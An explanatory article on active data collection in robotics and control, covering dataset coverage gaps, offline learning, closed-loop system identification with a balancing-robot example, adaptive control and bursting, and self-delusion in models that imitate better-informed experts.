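# Active data collection, and why a learned model cannot anticipate its own influence on its data

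## How a system's behaviour enters its training data

Active data collection, in machine learning, means choosing a system's actions for the information their results will provide. It matters for machines that act, such as robots and self-driving cars, because they can record only the results of actions that were taken. For example, a robot arm might learn to pick up cups from recordings of careful, skilled people steering it by remote control. These recordings will contain few missed grasps. The trained arm will be clumsier than the people, at least at first, so it will miss. It then needs to know how a cup moves when a finger clips the rim, but it has hardly any recordings of that.

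Public datasets have roughly this shape. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, describe about 350 hours of recordings that 50 people at 13 institutions made by steering the same type of arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. After each attempt the operator marked whether it had succeeded. The dataset counts 76,000 successes. It also includes roughly 16,000 attempts that the operators marked as unsuccessful, about one in six, but these do not count towards its stated size. Later users may drop the failures altogether: the training set that *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, draws from DROID has 74,604 episodes, every one of them a success. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, explain the habit. Failures take up time and put hardware at risk, and training by imitation favours expert demonstrations, so curators filter the rest out.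 That makes sense if the aim is to copy good behaviour. (The filter is also a blunt one. An operator who misses, tries again and gets the cup would presumably still mark a success, so some fumbles survive.)

The gap is clearest in world models, which are learned models that predict the next observation from past observations and an action. *MiraBench* (2026), a test suite for such models, includes a case in which the instruction says that a humanoid robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The video model being tested generated a convincing video of a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful manipulation. The case illustrates the problem but doesn't establish the cause, because it is a single example and the failure was described to the model in text, not given as motor commands. Some teams now record failures on purpose. *WorldLine* (2026), for example,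 describes a dedicated set of missed grasps, slipping objects and unintended collisions.

### Policies and trajectories

A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. Control engineers have long called this a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. In this sense, the person with the headset controllers also has a policy, though an unwritten one.

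The data-collecting policy is whatever chose the actions during recording, whether a person, a script, an earlier model or a mixture. The deployed policy is the one that acts in the world after training. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of observations and actions, such as a single attempt at the cup.

An offline learner trains on a fixed record without acting further in the world, while an online learner acts, records the result and learns from it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reasons for training offline: a half-trained policy is dangerous in a hospital or on a road, and robot time is expensive. Large records also already exist. But an offline learner cannot test its estimates by acting on them. If an online learner overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and revises its estimate. *The Difficulty of Passive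 Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) points out that an offline learner can keep overrating the action until deployment.

A short formula, which Levine and colleagues take from the standard theory, separates what the policy contributes to a trajectory from what the world contributes. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ for the successive situations (the field says "states") and a₀, a₁, a₂ for the actions. The probability of a trajectory is then

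P(trajectory) = d(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here d is the starting distribution, the probability that an episode begins in situation s₀, for example with the cup in a particular spot and the arm in a particular pose. The factor π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to situation s′ when the system does a in s. These two factors alternate until the episode ends.

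T is the only one of the two repeating factors that describes the world. It contains the physics of cups and fingers, and a learner must know it to foresee the effects of its own actions. But no recording shows all of T. T is like an enormous table with a row for every pair of situation and action, where each recorded step adds one observation to one row. The policy determines which rows get observations. Ten thousand more hours of recordings from the same careful operators would fill in the rows for careful actions more precisely but leave "finger clips rim" nearly blank.

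A further difficulty arises when the operator is so consistent that the scene always determines the action. The scene alone is then enough to predict what comes next, so a model that ignores the action fits the record as well as one that uses it. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) examines this in a simplified linear setting, for models that have to infer actions from observations alone. It splits the data-collecting policy into a part determined by the observation and a random part. In its simulations, the model captured less information about the action when the determined part was larger.

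### The circle from data to policy to new data

Someone chooses a policy for collecting data, that policy produces a record, and training on the record yields a new policy. When the new policy acts, its own actions create new situations, such as having just nudged a cup or reached an awkward angle. What it has learned about T now has to hold in those situations, which the record may not contain.

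Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those met in use. For systems that act, it usually follows from the aim of training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the learned policy is supposed to be better than the one that produced the data, so it must act differently and will therefore visit different situations. A policy that only imitates the one that produced the data avoids this problem in theory, but only if the copy is perfect.

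The recordings should also cover the situations that the deployed policy will meet, but they have to be planned before that policy exists, because it is trained on them. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) state in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* that people who train a world model to improve policies generally do not know which policies it will have to serve. One answer is to prepare for all possible policies. According to *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), this would require a data-collecting policy that takes every action with positive probability.

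It is easy to try every action when the only choice is between two buttons on a web page. The robot arm in DROID has seven joints, and the system records its actions 15 times a second. Even if each joint could only turn one way, turn the other way or stay still, one second would allow about 10⁵⁰ different sequences of actions. No dataset will contain more than a tiny fraction of them, and learning is possible only because most sequences have much the same effects as similar sequences.

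This process can repeat, with the new policy's attempts becoming the next training data, as happens with robots that practise on their own. However, *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a collecting policy that keeps succeeding in familiar regions can add samples without adding any variety of behaviour.

When a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, its answers don't affect which photograph comes next, so mistakes only lower its accuracy. This fits the standard theory of machine learning, which assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. A robot arm breaks this assumption as its data is recorded, because it can reach each situation only by moving there from the previous one. Engineers often shuffle stored steps before training so that neighbouring ones do not arrive together, but, as *Ergodic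 Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) observes, shuffling only removes the correlation after collection. It does not change which situations the arm reached.

### When a fixed record is enough

None of this makes offline training hopeless. Levine and colleagues describe it as the business of answering "what if" questions: what would have happened if the system had acted differently? A fixed record can sometimes answer these exactly, and the trajectory formula shows how. Take one trajectory and divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If episodes start in the same way, d cancels. If the world responds in the same way, every T cancels as well. What remains is a product of ratios,

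π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_old(a₀ | s₀) × π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁) × …

and nobody needs to know any physics to compute it, only the two policies.

Suppose the operators close the gripper off-centre in 1% of grasps and the trained arm will do so in 10%. A thousand recorded grasps then contain about ten off-centre ones. Weighting each of those by 10 (0.10 / 0.01) and each centred grasp by about 0.91 (0.90 / 0.99) gives the old record the mix that the new arm would produce, before the new arm has moved. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It becomes less reliable over long sequences because the ratios multiply. An episode with three off-centre grasps in a row needs a weight of 1,000 and, if the operators' slips are independent, occurs once in a million recorded episodes.

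The calculation depends on three conditions, which also matter for a learner that models T without computing a ratio.

**The record covers the relevant situations and actions.** Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that a given policy would produce. Statisticians who work on causal inference, which estimates effects from records, call this requirement positivity or overlap. If the operators never grasp off-centre, the ratio's denominator is zero there. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging policies from logged data, notes that the data then contain no information about results in the missing region. A learned model will still make predictions there, but it will be extrapolating.

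Assumptions can fill part of the gap. If small changes in the grasp cause only small changes in the outcome, then recordings made one and three centimetres off-centre put limits on what happens at two. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* develops methods that report such limits instead of a single figure. But the assumption needs its own justification, especially for contact, where a few millimetres can be the difference between a firm grip and a dropped cup. Levine and colleagues assume adequate coverage because, they argue, an offline algorithm can do nothing about its absence. They also say they know of no useful general test for whether a dataset is good enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy.

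**The record must include every common cause of action and outcome.** An unrecorded factor that influences both is a confounder. Suppose the operators can see which cups are wet but the recordings don't show it, and the operators close the gripper more slowly on wet cups. Wet cups also slip more. Slow grips then go with dropped cups in the record, and a learner may conclude that gripping slowly causes drops, when it may prevent them. More recordings of the same kind would only increase the learner's confidence in this mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) applies the condition to medicine, where the data must capture all the information that clinicians use when they choose a treatment. For a sequence of decisions, this must hold at every step.

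One condition is that the world responds to an action in the same way whichever system is deployed. This holds for a cup, which falls the same way whoever knocks it, but it may not hold for people. If a self-driving car always gives way, other drivers can learn to cut in front of it, so the same gentle braking has a different result from the one in last year's recordings. The nearest standard assumption in causal inference is consistency, which *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) explains as requiring a single version of each treatment and no interference between the units that receive it. When the world's response to an action does change with the deployed system, the data depend on the model itself, through a function known in the theory of such cases as the distribution map.

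The nine cases that follow test these three conditions. The title's claim that a learned model cannot anticipate its own influence on its data holds only where at least one condition fails. Where all three hold, a model can learn from a fixed record what its actions will do, including actions its teachers rarely took, provided the record is large enough to contain a decent number of examples of them.

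### Choosing actions and choosing labels

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to record the missing data, which is called active data collection. It is easy to confuse with active learning, an older technique. In the most familiar form of active learning, a company has a million photographs on disk and money to label ten thousand, and a program picks the ones whose labels would help most. The photographs already exist, and picking one doesn't change the others or make them unavailable later. Related methods look for a "core set", a small subset that stands in for the whole collection.

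A robot has to create its data by acting rather than pick it from such a pile. To record a finger clipping a cup's rim, it has to move its arm to the cup and clip the rim. This moves the cup, which changes what the arm can try next. Selecting among 74,604 successful episodes cannot turn up a kind of failure that none of them contains.

Active collection can also involve people. *RECALL* (2026) compares two ways of gathering extra human demonstrations for a robot policy: from the ordinary starting positions, or from situations in which the robot's uncertainty was high. With matched amounts of data, the demonstrations from uncertain situations improved the policy more. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the gain was smaller when the researchers kept the old scaling of the robot's inputs and outputs. Bateman and colleagues instead collect data with a policy that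 selects actions whose consequences the existing data explain poorly. They added 500 such episodes to about 3,000 expert demonstrations and tested how well the resulting world model predicted the response of the robot's moving part to commands. On one of two test policies, it matched a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. On the other, which pushed the object away from its goal, it did about as well as a model trained on 19,000. The experiment ran entirely in simulation.

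## A feedback controller that hides the effect of its own actions

Feedback can make a record useless for predicting what a different controller would do, even in a system with one state and one action. Let x be the tilt of a two-wheeled balancing robot, measured from upright, and let u be the push from its motor. (A real robot's motion also depends on how fast it is tilting, but one number is enough to show the problem.) The next tilt, x', follows

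x' = ax + bu

When the motor is off, the tilt is multiplied by a at each step, and each unit of push changes the tilt by b. In the true system a = 1.4 and b = 1.0, so with the motor off a tilt grows by 40% per step and the robot falls over.

While the data are recorded, the robot runs a feedback controller, u = −0.8x, which pushes against the tilt in proportion to its size. Substituting this into the equation gives x' = 1.4x − 0.8x = 0.6x. Each tilt is 60% of the one before, so the robot stays up.

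From this record, a learner can determine only that a − 0.8b = 0.6, which is one equation with two unknowns. The true pair satisfies it, but so do infinitely many others, including a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. If training settles on that pair, the learned model will predict every recorded step perfectly and pass a test on new data collected with the same controller, even though it underestimates the motor's effect by half.

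The mistake matters once an engineer uses the model to design a faster controller, such as u = −2.5x.

| Controller | Learned model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.8x (as recorded) | x' = 0.6x | x' = 0.6x |
| u = 0 (motor off) | x' = 1.0x | x' = 1.4x |
| u = −2.5x (new) | x' = −0.25x | x' = −1.1x |

The model predicts that a tilt of 1 degree will become −0.25, then about 0.06, and soon vanish. In reality it becomes −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33. The robot rocks from side to side, each swing 10% larger than the last, and after 25 steps the tilt is more than ten times its starting size.

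A little algebra shows where the error comes from. For any controller of the form u = −kx, the recorded equation lets us replace a with 0.6 + 0.8b, which gives

x' = (0.6 − (k − 0.8)b)x

The record establishes the 0.6 but contains no information about b, which multiplies the whole effect of changing the controller. This is an extreme failure of coverage because the record, however long, contains exactly one action for each tilt.

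Least squares, a standard fitting method, fails here because it has to divide by Σx² × Σu² − (Σxu)², which is zero when u = −0.8x. Schoellig and colleagues state the requirement as a rank condition. For this robot, it means that if the recorded states form one row and the recorded actions form another, neither row may be a multiple of the other. Here the row of actions is −0.8 times the row of states. A neural network trained on the same data would still return an answer near one of the many pairs that fit, but which one would depend on its starting values and training settings.

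Outside knowledge can supply the missing information. If the motor's data sheet gives b = 1.0, then a = 1.4 follows from the record. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) illustrates with a similar small example that whether feedback data can determine a system's parameters depends on what the engineer already knows about the system and the controller, and on which inputs the engineer can vary.

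### Adding a probe

Without such knowledge, the cure is to add a known random number e to each action, so that u = −0.8x + e. The next tilt is then

x' = 0.6x + be

If x = 1 and e = 0.1, the true system moves to 0.70 while the learned model predicts 0.65. With no disturbances, that one step is enough to show that b is 1.0. The probe works because it is unrelated to the tilt or anything else that affects the robot. It is an intervention, meaning an action chosen independently of the process that normally determines it. Robot researchers do something similar when they add noise to demonstrations or randomly perturb a robot's play.

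Gusts and bumps also disturb real robots. With these disturbances written as w, the model becomes x' = 0.6x + be + w. The typical error in the estimate of b is roughly the standard deviation of the disturbances divided by that of the probe and by the square root of the number of steps. If both standard deviations are 0.1, then 100 steps give b to within about 0.1, which is easily enough to distinguish 1.0 from 0.5. A probe one-tenth the size needs 10,000 steps for the same accuracy.

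The gusts cannot replace the probe. They also push the robot into tilts that no controller caused, so x varies and u varies with it. But u is still −0.8x at every step, so the gusts only help to measure the 0.6 more precisely.

Control engineers call data persistently exciting when they vary enough to determine the unknown numbers. If the recorded pairs (x, u) are plotted as points on a plane, they all lie on one line through the origin under u = −0.8x, and adding a probe spreads them into a cloud around that line. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) defines persistent excitation as the points extending by at least some minimum amount in every direction, in every stretch of data of a certain length. The condition covers every stretch because an estimator that updates as it runs usually gives less weight to data as they age.

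Checking the actions alone can mislead when there are disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues describe a well-known result for linear systems without disturbances: if the action sequence is irregular enough, the data satisfy the rank condition. For this robot, the sequence is irregular enough unless every action is the same multiple of the one before. Without gusts, the recorded actions fail this test, because each is 0.6 times the one before. With gusts, the actions pass, but the data still fail the rank condition. The result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes there are no disturbances.

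*Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on power systems, notes that identification is impossible when the feedback only multiplies its input by a constant and no external signal enters, but that sufficiently complex feedback can make it possible. If the robot's controller also reacted to the previous tilt, it could push differently at the same current tilt, and gusts would then help reveal the effect of the push. Commands can help too, because telling the robot to lean forward changes the push for a reason other than the current tilt.

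Feedback can also bias the estimates. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that feedback makes a system's inputs correlate with its disturbances. Suppose a gust lasts for two steps. It tilts the robot, the controller pushes back, and the gust is still blowing when the next tilt is recorded. The wind is now a confounder, and an engineer who ignores it will conclude that tilts persist more than they do, so the estimate of a is too high. The estimate of b is still right on average, because the engineer drew the probe independently of the wind. A stronger probe also shrinks the error in a, since the wind then accounts for less of the tilt.

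The original record is enough to show that u = −0.8x keeps the robot upright, even though it doesn't determine a or b. Schoellig and colleagues point to a line of research on which data suffice for which control task, and some of these tasks don't require persistent excitation.

### Actions that steer and investigate

Each probe disturbs the robot. With gusts of standard deviation 0.1 and no probe, the average squared tilt is about 0.016. A probe of the same size as the gusts doubles it. The smaller probe adds only 1%, but it has to run for 10,000 steps instead of 100. The total extra squared tilt is about 1.6 either way, but with the smaller probe the engineer takes longer to learn b.

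Knowing b also lets the robot choose a better controller. If only tilt counts, the best controller for the true system is u = −1.4x, which cancels each tilt in one step and lowers the average squared tilt to 0.01. This improvement makes up for the extra tilt caused by probing after about 280 steps. The experiment is clearly worthwhile if the robot will run for a month, but if it will run for only another 50 steps, the robot should keep its current controller.

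In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum built a theory around this trade-off, which he called dual control. Bernhardsson and Åström write in their lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, that such control should be "directing as well as investigating". A dual controller chooses each action for its immediate effect and for how much the information it reveals will improve all later actions. In principle, this determines when to probe and how hard.

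Dual control is hard to compute because the controller has to plan over every belief it might come to hold about the system, as well as every tilt. For the balancing robot, a bell-curve belief about a and b takes five numbers: two averages, two variances and a covariance. Adding the tilt makes six. A table with 100 values for each would have a trillion entries, even though the system has only one state and one action. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, reports that the dual control problem proved computationally intractable even in the simplest cases.

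### Bursting

Adaptive control is a less demanding alternative. An adaptive controller estimates a and b while it runs, treats the latest estimates as true, and adjusts its gain k to match. In its basic form it never probes on purpose. Such a controller can work well for long periods and then fail without obvious cause, which engineers call bursting. Brian D. O. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms were prone to it.

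On the balancing robot, a burst would go roughly like this. The controller keeps the tilt close to zero, so the pushes are also close to zero, and almost any values of a and b fit the data. Small disturbances shift the estimates, and because wrong estimates cause hardly any prediction error, they are not corrected. The gain changes along with the estimates. In the true system, gains between 0.4 and 2.4 keep the robot upright. Once the gain drifts past 2.4, the robot rocks with growing swings. These swings are large compared with the disturbances, and the gain is changing as well, so the data separate a from b. The estimates recover, the robot settles, and the drift can start again.

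Tsakalis proved how little disturbance this needs. The numbers from the table illustrate his construction. If x and u stay below 0.01 in size, the predictions of the true pair (1.4 and 1.0) and the wrong pair (1.0 and 0.5) differ by less than 0.009. A disturbance of that size can therefore make the wrong pair look exactly right, and a good estimator will converge on it. If the tilt then reaches 1 with the controller u = −2.5x, the wrong pair's prediction is off by 0.85, more than 90 times the largest disturbance. A smaller disturbance can lead to the same eventual error if the signals during the quiet period shrink too. This is a worst case, with disturbances chosen to mislead the estimator. It shows that no estimator of this broad type is immune, but not how often bursts occur in practice.

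The obvious remedy is enough excitation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reviews results showing that persistent excitation makes the estimates converge, and that they stay reliable under disturbances if the excitation is strong enough relative to those disturbances. Another remedy, the dead zone, stops updating the estimates when the prediction error is small enough to be noise. This helps if the system never changes. But if the motor slowly wears while the robot stands still, b changes without causing noticeable error, and Tsakalis showed that dead zones then do not protect against a large error when the robot next has to move.

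*MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) shows that the problem also occurs in moving horizon estimation, a more modern method than the algorithms Anderson studied, which repeatedly refits a model to a recent window of measurements. In the paper's example, the input is informative only now and then. Between those moments the parameter estimate drifts, and a large error appears when the informative input returns. The longer the drift lasts, the larger the error. The paper proposes pulling the estimate towards a fixed initial guess instead of the latest estimate. This stops the drift but adds no information about the parameter, so the estimate is only as good as the guess while the input is uninformative.

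### Alternating identification and design

Twenty years later, Anderson (2005) argued in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control. One reason he gives is that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that the adaptive algorithm recommends may make the system unstable. The switch from u = −0.8x to u = −2.5x is an example of such a change.

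The quality of a model therefore depends on the controller that will use it. Gevers illustrates this with a system that returns to rest by itself and a model that doesn't. In the true system the rate of change of y is −y + u, and in the model it is just u. Under strong feedback, u = −100y, the true system returns to rest at a rate of 101 and the model at a rate of 100, so the model is nearly perfect for designing that controller, even though it is absurd as a description of the system. Under weak feedback, u = −0.1y, the rates are 1.1 and 0.1, and the same model is useless.

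So an engineer who can afford only a simple model should make it accurate where the future controller needs accuracy. The trouble, as with any policy trained on a record, is that the future controller doesn't exist yet. Gevers (2001), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, shows what this does to the mathematics. Write θ for the model's parameters and G(θ) for the model. For a common design goal, the gap between the real and the intended behaviour of the controlled system can be written as a filtered prediction error:

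gap = S × [y − G(θ)u]

Here y and u are the recorded outputs and actions, and S is a fixed filter that gives more weight to some frequencies than to others. This looks like an ordinary fitting problem: choose θ to make the error small. But y and u come from the real system running under a controller, and the controller was designed from θ. The correct version is

gap = S × [y(θ) − G(θ)u(θ)]

Changing θ changes the data as well as the model. Ordinary fitting cannot minimise this objective, because the data y(θ) and u(θ) don't exist until someone tries that θ.

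During the 1990s, control engineers therefore began to work in rounds. In each round, they recorded data with the current controller running, fitted a model, designed a new controller from it, and installed that controller. On the balancing robot, one cautious round is enough. Starting from the wrong model, the engineer might raise the gain only slightly, to u = −1.0x. The model predicts that the next value of x will be 0.5x, but it is actually 0.4x. Together with the 0.6x observed under the old controller, this gives b = 1.0 and a = 1.4, so changing the controller provides the information that a probe would have. Real systems take more rounds because they are more complicated than their models, and the best simple model changes with the controller.

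Kosut (2001) compares the cautious version to learning to windsurf, where you begin with loose control and tighten it as you learn. He adds that the moments just before a fall may carry new information about how much tighter the control can become.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that data recorded with feedback running lead to the best controllers, provided that the model is flexible enough to represent the true system. Such data still need a probe or a changing command to be informative. Many engineers had believed that a valid experiment required switching the feedback off, which would make the balancing robot fall over. Gevers recounts that process engineers welcomed the change because they had never liked switching the feedback off, and that the first industrial applications appeared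 within months of the theory.

But each round of the alternation fits θ to data from the previous controller, so it does not account for how a new θ would change the data. Gevers reports a proof that, for the design goal above, the rounds do not in general converge to the best achievable controller. They can also lead to an unstable one, so later work concentrated on limiting the size of each update.

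### Current learning-based control

Most of the methods that Schoellig and colleagues review still learn a model from a fixed dataset before the controller runs, and their review states that these methods depend on the data being informative enough. The newer methods differ mainly in how they handle what the data don't determine.

A robust method chooses a controller that works for every model that remains plausible. Suppose the balancing robot's engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula from the start of the section shows that any gain between about 0.54 and 1.86 keeps the robot upright for every such b. The engineer can therefore reject a gain of 2.5 without collecting new data. But the range for b has to come from outside the record. If b could be any positive number, the only gain known to be safe would be 0.8.

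Schoellig and colleagues give a fuller example, in which a simulated car crosses hilly ground under a speed limit. The car's model of the terrain comes from measurements with a gap in the middle, and it includes an estimate of its uncertainty. A controller that ignored the uncertainty broke the speed limit. One that kept a margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but performed worse on the task. Adding measurements from inside the gap improved its performance at the same margin, with no violations. But the margin is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate. A second example in the same tutorial shows that a model with the wrong built-in assumptions can have low estimated uncertainty and still be wrong where it has no data.

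Other methods collect the missing data deliberately. They choose experiments that should most reduce uncertainty in the parameters, or approximate dual control by adding a term for information to the controller's usual objective. The designer sets the balance between the two terms, which avoids Feldbaum's intractable calculation but gives up his exact answer. Probing still disturbs the system being controlled. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) fits neural networks to data recorded under feedback. It compares weak and strong probes on a robot that its controller is driving to a target, and the stronger probe pushes the robot further off its path. The paper leaves a procedure that alternates identification and control to future work.

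Event-triggered learning saves effort by updating the model only when its predictions become inaccurate. On the balancing robot, this trigger would never fire under u = −0.8x, because the wrong model predicts that controller's results perfectly. It could fire one step after the switch to u = −2.5x, when a tilt of 1 becomes −1.1 instead of the predicted −0.25. That one step would be enough to work out b. If the robot then went back to its old controller, the next tilt would be −0.66.

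## A model of an expert that takes its own actions as evidence

The balancing robot's record failed because it contained only one action for each tilt. But a record can contain every action many times and still mislead a learner, if whoever chose the actions knew something that isn't in the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

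Half of the recorded games therefore read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". A model trained on them predicts the expert as well as anyone could without seeing the arrangement. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

When the model plays instead of the expert, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. The record of the game is now "box 1", just as it would be if the expert had chosen, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2, but it will find the frog half the time. The model is treating its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

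### Conditioning and intervening

Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box that someone opens. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each arrangement once a box is open:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / (the sum of this product over both arrangements)

The term P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert opens box a when the prize is in box θ. It is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise. When the expert opens box 1, the product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 if the prize is there and 1/2 × 0 = 0 if it isn't, so the prize is in box 1 with probability 1. This is called conditioning on the action, and it is correct when the expert opened the box.

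When the model opened the box, its choice had nothing to do with θ, so P(a | θ) has to go. The probability of each arrangement stays at 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = 1/2

The "do" marks the action as an intervention, like the random probe that revealed the strength of the balancing robot's motor. This removes only the evidence from the choice itself, so if the model opens box 1 and sees a frog, it should still conclude that the prize is in box 2.

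The model would make this error even if the record included failures. Suppose the expert slips and opens the wrong box in 10% of games, so the record contains many frogs. Conditioning then gives a probability of 0.9, but the correct answer for a model that picks at random is still 1/2.

The original record can't show that 1/2 is correct either. If a host secretly put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the record would look identical, but anyone who opened a box would win, and conditioning would give the right answer. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the causal order of the arrangement and the action. To choose between the two calculations, you have to know whether the arrangement or the action came first.

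### Repeated choices

A few bad results may not correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues extend the game to five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is good and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

When the expert plays machine 3, the odds that it is the good one, against any other machine, rise by a factor of 6 (0.6 / 0.1). A payout multiplies them by 3 (0.75 / 0.25) and a loss divides them by 3. If the model plays machine 3 itself, loses, and counts its own choice as evidence, the odds therefore double. Starting from 20%, the probability that machine 3 is the good one becomes:

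| Result of one play | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| Loss | 33% | 8% |

A model that conditions on its own actions grows more confident in a machine each time it plays that machine, whatever the result. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method, with machine 1 as the good one. In one of the conditioning runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. It settled mostly on machine 2 in another run, and found machine 1 only in the third. In all three runs with interventions, the model tried more machines early on and ended up mostly on machine 1. Three runs per method are too few to show how often the delusion leads the model to the wrong machine, but *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) reports the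 same tendency to repeat early choices in the same game.

Vuorio and colleagues also show that the size of the delusion depends on how much the expert's choices reveal about the hidden factor compared with how much the world's responses do. If the good machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would divide the odds by 19. That outweighs the factor of 6, so the model would soon give up on a bad machine.

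An everyday example is a self-driving car. Human drivers hear the weather forecast and slow down on icy days, even where they can't see the ice. A car trained on recordings of their driving, without the forecast, can learn that fast driving goes with dry roads. It may then infer from its own speed that there is no ice. On a straight road, little would contradict this inference until the car had to brake.

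Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models too, since people who write text usually know things they leave out of it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The model then has to continue text that contains this name. In its training data, a name in that position usually came from someone who knew the author, so the model continues as if Maxwell were correct. This effect could plausibly contribute to the false statements that language models produce, but neither paper tests it on a full-scale model.

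### Why more demonstrations do not help

A million more games with the same expert would only confirm that opened boxes contain prizes. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and results.

Trying to train the model as a player on these recordings shows why. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2. An engineer could switch to another recording that starts with box 2, but the prize was in box 2 in that game, so the switch would move the prize to the model's choice and the model would win again.

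Vuorio and colleagues prove an exception: a learner can work out the hidden factor from each recording separately if the factor stays fixed throughout the recording, and if the recording is endless and keeps returning to every combination of situation and action. In the slot machine example, the expert sometimes plays all five machines, so a few hundred plays in one recording would show which machine pays best. The learner could then compare its own payouts with those in each recording, ignoring who chose which machine. A game with the boxes ends after one opening, so extra games never provide this information. Longer recordings of the same hidden situation would help, if the expert varied their actions.

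### Remedies

If the record includes what the expert knew, and the model can also see this during play, the model opens the right box, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If the model can see it only in the record, it can still use the formula for interventions, but it needs examples of what happens when someone opens the wrong box. The record lacks this coverage if the expert never slips, but the expert who slips in 10% of games provides enough examples.

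Another option is to take the extra knowledge away from the expert. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for a different reason, to make robots and game-playing agents better at new tasks. People steered a robot arm to push a peg into a hole while a mask covered the shape of the hole in their camera images. They had to explore, and policies trained on their demonstrations did better on unseen tasks than policies trained on demonstrations by fully informed people. The recordings kept the unmasked images, so the experiment did not test self-delusion. But the idea should carry over to the slot machines, because a demonstrator who doesn't know which machine is good can choose only on the basis of earlier results, which are in the record.

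Engineers who know the causal structure can remove the misleading term by hand. This takes one line of algebra in the boxes example, but for a driver or a surgeon, someone would first have to work out everything the expert might have known. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such demonstrations alone as an open problem.

Their own solution, which they call counterfactual teaching, is to let the model act while an expert who knows the hidden factor corrects it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every action the expert might take and draws its own action from those probabilities. The expert then reveals what they would have done. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, rather than to the action the model took. The model's action and the world's response to it become part of the history for the next prediction.

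This works because the learner chose its past actions without knowing the hidden factor. Those actions therefore help to predict the expert's next correction only through their results, and the model learns to use them only in that way. In recordings of the expert playing the slot machines, an expert who has just played machine 3 and lost plays it again about 27% of the time. If an uninformed learner opens with machine 3 and loses, the expert would recommend it next only about 14% of the time, a figure that only data from the learner's own play can provide.

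Counterfactual teaching resembles DAgger, an earlier method in which an expert labels the situations that an imitator reaches. DAgger was designed to correct an imitator that drifts into unfamiliar situations, but in counterfactual teaching even a perfect copy of the expert, trained on unlimited data, would need the corrections. Both methods need an expert available during training, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes as unrealistic in many applications.

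Douglas and colleagues tried retraining a model on its own actions without further help from an expert. They used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A small neural network trained on their games could only guess the five changing switches, but it wrongly predicted that its guesses would open the lock. The researchers then let it play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of an open lock with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, which makes sense because retraining could correct its predictions but not reveal the five unknown settings.

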